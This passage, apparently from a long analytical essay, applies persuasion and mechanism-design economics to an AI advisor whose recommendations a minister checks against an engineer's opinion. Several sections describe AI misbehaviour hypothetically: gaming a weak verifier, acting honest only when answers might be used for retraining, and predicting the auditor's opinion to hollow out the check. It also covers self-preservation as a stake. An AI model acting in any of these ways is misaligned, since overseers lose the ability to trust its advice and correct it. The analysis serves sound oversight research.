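The minister's 80% depends on a rule that the advisor can't break, but in some cases genuine evidence may partly replace such a rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the advisor runs tests in private and then decides which results to show. It can hide a result but can't fake one, and the decision-maker doesn't know how many tests it was able to run. Under general conditions, this advisor can still do as well as one bound to the rule that suits it best. A chatbot that offers only its opinion provides neither a binding rule nor genuine evidence.

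Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, studies an advisor who always prefers the same action and can say anything. The decision-maker has a private signal, but it contains no information about the state that the advisor lacks. She can use it only to verify what the advisor says.

Whether talking to the advisor helps her depends on whether the signal is *ordered*. Call a project's full description its type, and let p(s | v) be the probability of signal s when the type is v. The signal is ordered if one can rank its possible values so that the ratio

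p(s | v) / p(s | w)

never falls as s moves up the ranking, for any good type v and any bad type w. In other words, all good projects differ from all bad ones in the same way, by tending to produce higher signals.

Silva proves that if the signal is ordered, the decision-maker gains nothing from the advisor, whatever her prior. The advisor's message in effect chooses how she will respond to her signal. She can replace any response with a rule that she approves only when her signal is above some cut-off, chosen so that she approves good projects just as often and bad projects no more often. She therefore loses nothing by offering only cut-offs. Every advisor then picks the lowest one she offers, whether its project is good or bad, so she learns nothing from the choice. The result holds even if she can commit in advance to how she will respond.

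The engineer's opinion is ordered because it has only two values and there is one type of good project and one type of bad. So without commitment, the 60% engineer still leaves the minister at 70%. Commitment without the engineer also leaves her at 70%, and she reaches 80% only when she has both.

Silva's assumption that the signal serves only to verify the advisor's claims matters here. He cites a model by Deniz Kattwinkel in which the decision-maker privately knows what it would cost to give the advisor an object, and the advisor knows what the object is worth. Her information then bears directly on the decision, and talk can be useful even when the cost and the object's worth are related in an orderly way.

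### Letting the advisor choose the test

Many signals are not ordered, because things can be good in different ways. Silva's main example is a firm deciding whether to promote a worker whose value is the sum of technical and social skill. The worker knows both skills, and the firm has a noisy score for each. The firm offers the worker a choice of three evaluation tracks. The default track weighs both scores as the firm would have done without asking, and the other two each count only one score, technical or social. The firm sets the pass marks so that unsuitable workers do no better on a single-score track than on the default. Workers who excel at one skill choose the track that tests it, and good all-rounders stay on the default. The firm therefore promotes more specialists without promoting more unsuitable workers.

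The minister could do something similar with two experts. Suppose that 20 of her 30 good projects are good because demand is strong and the other 10 because the design is exceptional, while the 70 bad ones have neither. An economist judges demand correctly 80% of the time, and an engineer does the same for design. If the advisor gives no advice, she does best to follow the economist and ignore the engineer, because strong demand is more common than exceptional design. She then approves 16 of the projects with strong demand, 2 of those with exceptional designs and 14 of the bad ones, and is right 74% of the time.

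Now she lets the advisor name the expert who will decide. For a well-designed project, naming the engineer raises the chance of approval from 20% to 80%. For a project with strong demand, naming the economist also gives an 80% chance. A bad project has a 20% chance with each expert, so the advisor has no reason to prefer either. She approves 24 good projects and still only 14 bad ones, and is right 80% of the time.

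This works without anyone having to commit to anything. If the advisor names the engineer for about a third of the bad projects and the economist for the rest, the minister's best response is to follow whichever expert is named. The advisor also gains, because its approvals rise from 32 to 38. Silva concludes that self-appraisals are useful in jobs that call for several skills but pointless in jobs that can be done well in only one way.

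An advisor may also know which of the decision-maker's sources is competent. In another of Silva's examples, the author of a scientific paper knows which referee can judge it, and the other referees' reports are noise. The editor does best by letting the author choose the referee and then following that referee's verdict. This works only if even the author of a terrible paper prefers the competent referee to an ignorant one, which is not always true.

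### Making the advisor be specific

A signal can also fail to be ordered when quality is a single number, depending on the kind of errors it makes. Silva describes a seller who knows a product's exact quality and a buyer whose test usually shows that quality but sometimes shows another one at random. For some priors, the buyer does best by asking the seller to state the quality and buying only if the test result matches. A seller with a good product tells the truth, because exaggerating would make a match less likely. A seller with a bad product picks a good quality at random to report, hoping the test will happen to show the same one.

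For example, suppose the minister's projects come in ten equally common grades, of which the top three are good. Her test shows the true grade with probability 0.55 and each of the other nine with probability 0.05. If she relies on the test alone and approves whenever it shows a good grade, she approves 19.5 good projects and 10.5 bad ones per hundred, and is right 79% of the time. If the advisor must name the grade and she approves only when the test shows the same grade, she approves 16.5 good projects and 3.5 bad ones, and is right 83% of the time. The gain comes entirely from making the advisor name the exact grade. If the advisor only had to say "good", she would be back to approving whenever the test showed a good grade.

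The advisor faces no fine or bet, and a mismatch only loses it the approval. But the arrangement is bad for the advisor, whose approvals fall from 30 to 20. Even a good project now has a 55% chance of approval, down from 65%, so the advisor would rather say nothing and let the test decide. The minister therefore has to treat a refusal to name a grade as a sign of a bad project and reject the project. Cheap talk also always allows an outcome in which she ignores the advisor and it has no reason to say anything useful, so Silva's result shows that informative advice is possible but doesn't guarantee it. The advisor has to speak before it knows the test result, because otherwise it could just announce the grade the test had shown.

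## Can higher stakes make up for a weak signal?

In Silva's examples, an advisor whose claim fails a test loses only the approval it wanted. If it could lose more, a much weaker test might keep it honest. In theory, the engineer's opinion would only need to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

Suppose the engineer is right 51% of the time and gives his opinion after the advisor has spoken. No rule binds the advisor, but a "good" recommendation now comes with a bet. If the advisor says "good", the minister approves the project, and the advisor gains an amount K if the engineer agrees and loses K if he disagrees. If the advisor says "bad", the minister rejects the project and neither side pays anything.

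Let G be what an approval is worth to the advisor, in the same units as K. The engineer likes a bad project 49% of the time, so recommending one brings the advisor, on average,

G + 0.49K − 0.51K = G − 0.02K.

Lying therefore gains it nothing once K is at least 50G. When the project is good, the bet brings it 0.02K on average, on top of the approval. If we assume that it tells the truth when it can't gain by lying, it recommends all the good projects and no bad ones, and the minister is always right. For an engineer of accuracy q, the stake must satisfy

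K ≥ G / (2q − 1).

The minister uses the engineer's opinion only to settle the bet, so she approves every recommended project, even when he objects. His opinion adds nothing as evidence, but using it to check the advisor raises her result from 70% to 100%. Silva's theorem that such a signal makes talking to the advisor useless doesn't apply here, because it assumes a decision-maker who can only approve or reject and can't make the advisor pay.

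### Bets that only a liar expects to lose

The idea comes from work on auctions. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) considers bidders who know something about each other that the seller doesn't. If a bidder who values the object highly has reason to expect high bids from others, the seller can attach to her bid a bet on what the others will bid. The paper gives the exact conditions under which a well-designed auction earns the seller as much, on average, as if he had known what every bidder was willing to pay.

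Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, set out the general recipe. For each type t, here one version of what the informed party knows, the designer looks for payments h(s), one for each value s of the signal, such that

Σ h(s) p(s | t) = 0, and Σ h(s) p(s | t′) < 0 for every other type t′.

A party of type t then breaks even by reporting t, and any other type that makes the same report loses on average. That loss may be tiny, but the designer can scale up all the payments until it exceeds whatever the lie would gain. With one good type, one bad type and an engineer who gives one of two opinions, suitable payments exist unless he is right exactly half the time. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), correlation "even only to an arbitrarily small degree" is typically enough.

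*Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies a case closer to the minister's. A buyer deals with a single seller who knows his own costs, and a public signal related to those costs arrives after they sign the contract. With the 51% engineer as the signal, the advisor receives 24.5G if the engineer agrees with its recommendation and pays 25.5G if he disagrees. An honest advisor breaks even on average, while one that recommends a bad project loses an average of G, which cancels its gain from the approval. The even bet at K = 50G costs the minister more because it pays an honest advisor an average of G for every good project.

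### When the advisor can lose only so much

Stakes this high may be impossible to enforce. The table gives them as multiples of G.

| Engineer's accuracy | Stake in the even bet | Largest loss in the fair bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

A cap on losses therefore sets the weakest signal that still works. If the advisor can lose at most c times G, the fair bet deters lying only when

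q ≥ c / (2c − 1).

With a cap of 10G, the engineer must be right about 53% of the time, and with a cap of 2G, 67% of the time. If the advisor can lose no more than the approval is worth, the engineer must always be right. Danau and Vinella derive the condition behind this formula for agents with *limited liability*, meaning that their losses are capped.

A penalty of 2G can work with a much weaker engineer if the minister knows exactly how much the advisor values approval. Suppose she offers no reward and takes 2G whenever the engineer objects to a recommendation. With the 51% engineer, the advisor loses 1.02G on average by recommending a bad project, slightly more than the G it gains from approval, and 0.98G by recommending a good one, slightly less. But an advisor that valued approval 3% more than she thought would recommend everything, and one that valued it 3% less would recommend nothing.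 With the fair bet, she only needs to know an upper limit on G, so the high stakes serve partly to allow for error in her estimate.

If the advisor can't lose even as much as G, perfect information isn't enough. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models an organization that awards a prize, such as a grant or a job, based on what candidates say about themselves. The organization later learns the truth about the winner, but can then destroy only part of the prize's value. An aid agency, for example, can bar a dishonest contractor from future grants but may not be able to recover everything it has paid. To stop weak candidates from exaggerating, the organization has to leave them some chance of winning honestly.

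The same logic applies to the minister. Suppose she always finds out afterwards whether a project was good, and can cancel 80% of what the advisor gained from a bad one. Lying about a bad project still earns the advisor 0.2G. To make honesty earn as much, she would have to approve a fifth of the projects the advisor calls bad. That is 14 of every hundred projects overall, so she would be right 86% of the time. If she could cancel less than 4/7 of the gain, she would do better to ignore the advisor and reject everything.

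### Honest advisors lose bets too

The 51% engineer objects to 49% of good projects, so an honest advisor loses almost half its bets. With K at 50G, the advisor has about a 38% chance of ending up behind over the 30 good projects in a hundred. Its total winnings would typically be about 270G above or below the average, nine times what all 30 approvals are worth. A risk-averse advisor might prefer to recommend nothing. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits the economist Jacques Robert with showing that Crémer and McLean's result fails if the bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.

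Because the bet deters lying, the minister knows that any advisor she penalizes told her the truth. She still has to collect the penalty, because an advisor that expected her to relent could lie. She might also be too keen to collect. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that someone who profits from penalties may impose them on truthful people to recover a loss. If the engineer speaks only to the minister, by telephone, she can claim that he objected when he didn't. Danau and Vinella therefore assume that the signal is "hard" information, on which the two sides can base an enforceable contract. The engineer would have to write down his opinion and show it to both sides after the advisor has spoken. The advisor would then have a strong incentive to find out beforehand what he was going to write. *Information acquisition and full surplus extraction* (Bikhchandani, 2010) examines this incentive.

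To set the stake, the minister also needs to know how often the engineer is right. If he is right 50.5% of the time instead of 51%, a stake of 50G makes lying cost only 0.5G, and the advisor recommends every bad project. If he is right less than half the time, the bet rewards recommending bad projects. To tell a 51% engineer from a coin flip with reasonable confidence, the minister would need to check about 10,000 of the engineer's past opinions against the facts. Critics of Crémer and McLean's auction often blame its odd result on the assumption that everyone knows such probabilities exactly, according to *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014).

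Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) relax that assumption in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*. Their designer knows only that the informed party's beliefs about the signal lie within some range. They find that such schemes still work with a little uncertainty but fail with a lot. If the minister knows only that the advisor puts the engineer's accuracy between 0.505 and 0.515, she can be safe by doubling the stake to 100G, but no stake is high enough if the range includes 0.5.

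### What could an AI system lose?

These models concern people and firms, who care about money. A fine on an AI system's developer might lead the developer to change the system, but the closest equivalent to paying the system itself is probably its reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a *verifier* (usually a program) marks an AI model's answers right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those marked right. This can work whether or not the model wants the reward in any sense.

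Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze what happens when the verifier makes random mistakes. In their model, the direction of learning depends on

J = P(accepts a correct answer) − P(accepts a wrong answer).

For a verifier that is right with probability q in both cases, J is 2q − 1, the same factor as in the bet. If J is positive, correct answers gradually replace wrong ones, provided the model sometimes produces correct answers to begin with, whereas a negative J has the opposite effect. A weak verifier with positive J slows learning but leads to the same final accuracy as a strong one, so repetition makes up for a weak signal, as high stakes do in a single bet.

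Enlarging the reward alone wouldn't speed this up under the training method they study. The method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers and divides the difference by the group's spread, so multiplying every reward by 50 changes almost nothing. The size of the reward does matter if training also rewards something else, such as winning the user's approval. If each approval earned the advisor G in training and the 51% engineer's verdict decided the rest of its reward, that verdict would again have to be worth at least 50G.

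Experiments partly support the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes the verifier about as reliable as the 60% engineer. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, it learned nothing. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. When training is limited, random errors can also lower the final score as well as slow learning.

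Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. In another experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. If the engineer had a consistent weakness, such as favoring projects with detailed budgets, training the advisor on his opinions could teach it to supply detailed budgets for bad projects. Raising the reward would only reinforce that behavior.

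Other AI systems can supply the signal too. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an answer by how much it helps a small model predict what another participant will say:

score = log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer).

In Qiu and colleagues' method, as in Crémer and McLean's auction, the reward depends on how the parties' information is related, and nobody needs to know the right answer. The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that scored the answers had only 0.135 billion parameters. However, only one of the four participants was told to deceive, so there were honest answers to predict. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is each participant's best strategy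 if the others are honest too, but the proof doesn't cover participants that collude.

An advisor with long-term aims might care about training mainly because training could change those aims. It would then have a reason to answer honestly when it thought its answers might be used to retrain it, and to favor approval when it thought they wouldn't. A reward in training would restrain such an advisor after deployment only if the advisor couldn't tell the two situations apart.

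Continued use is closer to a stake in the bet, since an advisor that the minister drops loses its influence over later projects, quite apart from any damage to its reputation. Suppose she drops it for good the first time the engineer objects to a recommendation. Let V be what an honest advisor expects to gain from a new project and all those after it, and d the weight it gives to the next project relative to the present one. Then

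V = 0.3(G + dqV) + 0.7dV,

because it recommends the 30% of projects that are good and survives each recommendation with probability q. Recommending a bad project gains it G but costs it dV with probability q. It therefore stays honest if qdV is at least G, which works out as

d ≥ 1 / (0.7 + 0.6q).

If the engineer is right 90% of the time, the threat of being dropped can keep the advisor honest as long as it values the next project at least 81% as much as the present one. If the engineer is right only 51% of the time, the advisor must value the next project at least 99.4% as much, and the minister would on average drop an honest advisor after about two recommendations. An advisor with long-term aims is easier to keep honest because it has more to lose. But the calculation assumes that every approval is equally valuable to the advisor. If one project would advance its aims more than all its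 later advice could, the threat of being dropped wouldn't stop it from lying about that project.

Withdrawing the advisor from service for every user may be a heavier penalty, depending on what the advisor wants. An advisor that aimed to keep itself running would lose everything, but one that only wanted projects approved might lose very little if its replacement came from the same developer and also favored approval. The advisor would also have little reason to believe the threat, since a minister could hardly get a system with millions of users withdrawn because one engineer disagreed with it.

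## What happens when the advisor can predict what the decision-maker knows?

An engineer who is right 60% of the time raised the minister's success rate from 70% to 80%, as long as the advisor was bound to a rule and couldn't tell which projects the engineer would object to. Suppose the advisor can guess the engineer's opinion before making a recommendation. The guess is right with probability r, and its errors don't depend on whether the project is good. The minister knows r but doesn't see the guess.

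An advisor that knows the state can already predict the engineer's opinion correctly 60% of the time by assuming he is right. The guess represents anything else the advisor knows about his opinion, perhaps because the minister mentioned it in her question. At r = 0.5 the advisor knows nothing more, and the minister is right 80% of the time, as before.

The engineer likes 18 of the 30 good projects and 28 of the 70 bad ones. The minister will approve a recommended project over the engineer's objection only if at least half of the recommended projects the engineer dislikes are good. The engineer dislikes 12 good projects, so the advisor can recommend at most 12 bad ones that the engineer dislikes. By the same reasoning, it can recommend up to 18 bad ones that the engineer likes.

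Without a guess, the advisor can't use all of that second allowance. It has to pick bad projects at random, and the engineer dislikes three of them for every two he likes, so by the time it has picked 12 he dislikes, it has picked only 8 he likes. With a guess, it can pick only from the bad projects it expects him to like. At r = 0.6, these include 60% of the 28 he likes and 40% of the 42 he dislikes, or about 17 of each. The advisor can therefore recommend 12 of each kind, and the minister is right 76% of the time.

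In general, 12 bad projects that he dislikes come with 8r/(1 − r) that he likes, so the probability that the minister is right is

0.88 − 0.08r/(1 − r).

This holds until the number he likes reaches the limit of 18, at r = 9/13, or about 0.69.

| Prediction accuracy (r) | Bad ones recommended that the engineer likes | Bad ones recommended that he dislikes | Approved, per 100 | Minister right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
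| 0.50 | 8 | 12 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 12 | 54 | 76 |
| 0.65 | 14.9 | 12 | 56.9 | 73.1 |
| 9/13 | 18 | 12 | 60 | 70 |
| 1.00 | 18 | 12 | 60 | 70 |

So the advisor can eliminate the benefit of the engineer's opinion even if it guesses that opinion wrong almost a third of the time. More accurate guesses don't help the advisor further, because no rule can produce more than 60 approvals in a hundred.

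At r = 9/13, the engineer likes 18 of the 30 good projects the advisor recommends and 18 of the 30 bad ones, so the minister learns nothing about a recommended project from his opinion. The engineer is still as accurate over all hundred projects, but the advisor has picked out the bad ones he tends to like. If the engineer is less accurate, the advisor can make his opinion uninformative with less accurate guesses. For an engineer who is right 51% of the time, the advisor needs to guess his opinion correctly only 52% of the time.

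The minister would find this hard to notice. The engineer likes 52% of the projects the advisor recommends when it can't predict him, and 60% when it predicts him well. He and the advisor therefore agree more often as the check gets weaker, and she could easily take that as a reason to trust both. She would also need to see roughly 300 recommendations to tell 52% from 60% with reasonable confidence.

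Counting how often the advisor correctly predicts the engineer's opinion might not reveal the problem either. At r = 0.6, the advisor is right at most 60% of the time, even when it combines its guess with its knowledge of the state, yet the minister has lost four of her ten extra points.

### Perfect prediction

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, call the case of r = 1 *omniscient persuasion*. In their example, a regulator wants to stop a depositor from pulling her money out of a bank that may be insolvent. The depositor has some information, but it comes from newspapers and public reports, so the regulator may know it too. He can't suppress it, but he can take it into account when deciding what to release.

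The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If the depositor stays, she gains y if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it isn't. Bergemann and Morris show that if her signal's accuracy is no more than 1/(1 + y), the regulator does as well as if she had no signal. For the minister, the prior odds of 3 to 7 take the place of y, so the limit is 0.7, the accuracy above which the engineer could change the minister's mind without any advisor. An advisor that can read her private signal perfectly in effect makes it public, and above the limit the minister does exactly as well as she would with the engineer alone.

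Bergemann and Morris also find that giving the decision-maker better information always narrows what an omniscient advisor can bring about. The minister's sudden drop when her engineer's accuracy passed 70.7% therefore can't happen here, but only because she has no extra benefit to lose.

The advisor can exploit the engineer's opinion without knowing it in any ordinary sense. *Information Design*, a survey (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), stresses that the advisor's messages only need to be able to depend on the decision-maker's information. A doctor who orders a test, for example, needn't know the patient's condition for the result to depend on it. Suppose the minister words her question more hopefully after a good report from the engineer, and a chatbot's answer changes with her wording. The answer then depends on the engineer's opinion, even if nothing inside the system amounts to a guess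 about him.

### Learning from her decisions

Predicting what the engineer said about one project is different from knowing how reliable he is in general. The minister gained earlier from keeping the engineer's reliability secret, but she may not be able to do so for long. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study an advisor that never sees the decision-maker's signals and has to infer how reliable they are from her actions. Their example is a shopping platform whose customers all consult the same review site before they buy.

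The advisor varies how believable its recommendations are and watches how often the decision-maker approves good projects and how often she approves bad ones. If her engineer is right 60% of the time, she approves none of the recommended projects when fewer than 40% of them are good, and all of them when more than 60% are. In between, she approves only those the engineer likes, which are 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The advisor can infer the engineer's accuracy from where her approval rates jump and by how much.

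Vurankaya and Topcu prove that the advisor's total loss from having to learn this grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of decisions. The limit on the average loss per decision therefore shrinks, but cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many decisions. One minister may never make that many, but a system that advises millions of people who rely on the same few outside sources could learn much faster. The proof assumes that the reliability of the decision-maker's source doesn't change, so replacing the engineer would force the advisor to start again. Even an advisor that has learned everything about the engineer's reliability gets only 50 approvals in a hundred, and it has to predict his opinions on particular projects to get 60.

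### When the advisor isn't bound to a rule

Silva remarks that if the advisor knows the decision-maker's signal before it speaks, she can't gain from its advice unless it can commit to how it will report. For each signal she might have, some message gives the best chance of approval, and the advisor would send that message for good and bad projects alike.

Letting the advisor choose whether an economist or an engineer would decide raised the minister's accuracy from 74% to 80%. This arrangement fails if the advisor knows both experts' opinions, because it can name whichever expert likes the project. If the minister kept following the named expert, she would approve about 25 good projects and 25 bad ones, and be right 70% of the time. She would do better to ignore the advisor and go back to the economist.

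Imperfect prediction does less damage here. If the advisor predicts each expert's opinion correctly 60% of the time, it still names the right expert for every good project, and bad approvals rise only from 14 to about 16. The decision-maker is then right about 78% of the time.

Silva's exception for advisors that can commit may seldom apply to AI systems. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. That claim seems a little too strong for a fixed model that anyone can test. But even if the advisor can commit, the minister needs it to commit to a rule that suits her, because the rule that suits the advisor best still leaves her at 70% once r reaches 9/13.

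### The bet

A bet on the engineer's opinion is even easier to defeat. With the 60% engineer, an even bet that he would agree with the recommendation deterred lying once the stake, K, reached five times the value of an approval, G.

Now suppose the project is bad but the advisor expects the engineer to like it. The probability that he will is

(1 − q)r / ((1 − q)r + q(1 − r)),

where q is his accuracy. This reaches one half when r = q. Below that point the bet still works, but it needs a higher stake, nearly 10G at r = 0.55. At r = 0.6 a lying advisor expects to break even on the bet and gains the approval as well. Above 0.6 it expects to win the bet too, so raising the stake only encourages it to lie.

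High stakes now also discourage honest recommendations. At r = 0.7 and a stake of 5G, the advisor would recommend exactly the projects it expects the engineer to like, about 16 good ones and 32 bad ones. If the minister approved them all, as the bet requires, she would be right only 54% of the time. No other single bet on the engineer's agreement would work, because a bad project the advisor expects him to like is a safer bet than a good one it expects him to dislike.

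Weak signals lose the most value when the advisor can predict them. A bet with high stakes made an engineer who is right 51% of the time as useful as one who is always right, but that bet fails at any stake if the advisor can guess his opinion 51% of the time.

### Betting on a forecast instead

The minister can partly repair the bet by making the advisor reveal what it expects. She asks it for the probability p that the engineer will like the project, and later charges it

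K × (p − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if he likes the project and 0 if he doesn't. This is a *scoring rule*, a payment that depends on how close a forecast comes to what happens. An advisor that believes p but states p′ pays K(p′ − p)² more on average, so it does best to state its true belief unless a false one would win it something else.

At r = 0.7, the advisor can have four different beliefs.

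| Project | Advisor's guess about the engineer | Probability that he likes it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Favorable | 78% |
| Bad | Favorable | 61% |
| Good | Unfavorable | 39% |
| Bad | Unfavorable | 22% |

The minister approves if the forecast is 78% or 39% and rejects if it is 61% or 22%. Approving at 39% but rejecting at 61% makes sense because each forecast reveals the state. To get a bad project approved, the advisor has to misstate its belief by at least 17 percentage points. If K is at least 35G, the advisor loses more from misstating its belief than it gains from the approval, so the minister is right every time.

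The value of K that she needs depends on how well the advisor predicts.

| Prediction accuracy (r) | Smallest K that deters all lies, in multiples of G |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 96 |
| 0.60 | none is enough |
| 0.65 | 88 |
| 0.70 | 35 |
| 0.80 | 59 |
| 0.90 | 183 |
| 0.99 | about 14,700 |
| 1.00 | none is enough |

At r = 0.6 the two middle beliefs are both exactly 50%, so no payment based on the engineer's opinion can separate them. The minister has to reject every project with a 50% forecast. She can still approve the good projects that the advisor expects the engineer to like, about 16 in a hundred, and her decisions are right about 86% of the time.

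As r approaches 1, the advisor becomes almost sure what the engineer will say, whether the project is good or bad. At r = 0.99, when it expects him to like a project, its forecast that he will is 99.3% if the project is good and 98.5% if it is bad. Other scoring rules need smaller payments than this one, but any rule that must work for every value of approval up to G needs payments that grow without limit as the forecasts converge. At r = 1, every forecast is 0 or 100%, and she can learn nothing about the project from it.

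The minister also has to know both q and r to read the forecasts. Suppose she thinks r is 0.7, but the advisor can't predict the engineer at all. An honest advisor then gives a forecast of 60% for every good project and 40% for every bad one. She would mistake the 60% for the 61% that indicates a bad project and reject it, and mistake the 40% for the 39% that indicates a good project and approve it, so she would get every project wrong.

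The minister also can't design the bets so that an honest advisor always breaks even. Crémer and McLean's auction scheme requires that none of the beliefs a bidder might hold, depending on what she privately knows, is a weighted average of the others. Lopomo and colleagues say that this condition typically holds, but it can't hold for the advisor's four possible beliefs, because they concern an opinion with only two possible values. At r = 0.7, for instance, any bet that breaks even for an advisor with a belief of 39% also breaks even or makes a profit for at least one of the advisors with beliefs of 22% and 61%. So the minister has to pay some honest advisors more than they lose.

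### Should AI systems know less about people?

If prediction does this much harm, one remedy is to build AI systems that can't predict people well. An early version of this idea appears in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website that collected ideas about AI alignment. It describes an AI that understands materials and technology but models minds only in limited, approved ways, partly so that it can't manipulate its programmers. The programmers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modeling a person, or even something that people had partly affected. That would cover almost everything a minister's advisor models, including the demand forecast.

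In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make an argument closer to the minister's problem. They imagine an AI designing a transit system for a new city. Its builders test it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with good supporting arguments. If the AI has no model of people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it has a model of what people approve of, the designs may appeal to the builders partly because of that model. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. As the student gets better at taking tests, the score becomes weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

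They describe the loss as a loss of independence between the AI's output and the human judgment that audits it. The minister's example is a simple numerical case of this. The engineer audits the advisor's recommendations, and the minister loses some or all of the benefit when a guess shares some information with the engineer's opinion.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't think their case is decisive. Even if an AI has no model of people, its builders will reject designs that look bad and adjust the system until the designs look good, which favors designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker. They also doubt that anyone can keep information about people out entirely, since even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. It also isn't obvious how to get useful work from such a system, because people's preferences are the usual guide to what counts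 as useful.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the last problem in a comment on Arbital. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that was safe until it began to think about people, since such a failure would point to a deep flaw that would probably cause harm in another way. This is a good objection to relying on ignorance to make a badly designed AI safe. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about audits, because the minister's advisor always leans towards approval and is still more truthful when it doesn't know the engineer's opinion.

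Garrabrant later debated the proposal with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant's main worry was about oversight. He thought researchers might learn to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or people, but he had no hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or help them.

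Shah replied that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, since it needs to know a great deal about them to sell things but very little to do physics. He conceded that even a system doing physics will learn much more about people if they judge how it reasons as well as whether its answers are right. But he thought this kind of oversight was one of the best ways to make AI safe, so a ban on modeling people would give up a strong protection for a weaker one. He added that the weaker protection might not last, because a system far more capable than people could learn about them quickly if its goals gave it a reason to.

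They still disagreed about which risk was worse. Garrabrant wanted more work on systems that don't model people because so few researchers were doing it, and Shah wanted most of the effort to go into oversight. Shah did favor steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Advising a minister is closer to sales than to physics in this respect, and chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so an advisor that knows nothing about people isn't a realistic option for her. Such an advisor might still predict what the engineer thinks. If he makes mistakes because he relies on a misleading site survey, an advisor that has read the same survey can predict many of his opinions without any model of him as a person.

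The minister only needs the advisor to know little about this engineer's opinion of this project. She can phone him after the advisor has given its advice, keep the call out of any records it can read, and ask him to rely on evidence it hasn't seen. These steps don't help if the advisor can work out his opinion from what it already knows about him, though she could also choose at random whom to call. Keeping his opinion from the advisor has a drawback, because an advisor that knew it could correct his mistakes or learn from what he noticed, so she would do better to share everything with an honest advisor.

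## How well can AI systems predict a particular person?

The minister starts to lose the benefit of her engineer as soon as the advisor can guess his opinions better than chance, and she has lost all of it once the guesses are right 9 times in 13. How much this matters in practice depends on how well AI systems can predict what one particular person thinks, rather than what similar people think on average.

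The most impressive results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions, for roughly two hours each. The same people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a model what a person had said, without the answer they wanted to predict, and told it to answer as that person would. They have since rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

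| Method of predicting survey answers | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| Claude, given demographic facts only | 60.4 |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4 |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5 |

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers. An earlier version of the study became known for a score of 85% on this scale, and the best simulation now reaches 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so the interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. That share is more informative than the 92% score, and it is large for opinions of this kind.

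In the games, however, the best-informed simulation missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). People's second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. So a detailed account of someone's life and views did not help predict what they would do with money at stake.

Models trained specifically to predict people do better than general ones. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) built Chiron by training a fairly small open model on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Chiron predicted 50.4% of withheld answers across 29 areas of behavior, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model given the same records. Part of this lead probably comes from learning how people in general answer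 each questionnaire. In four areas excluded from its prediction training, Chiron scored 39.1%, compared with 37.0% for the best of the other models.

### How much of this is about the individual?

Someone who predicts that a stranger likes holidays will usually be right without knowing anything about the stranger. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated this kind of success from knowledge of the individual. They wrote each answer as

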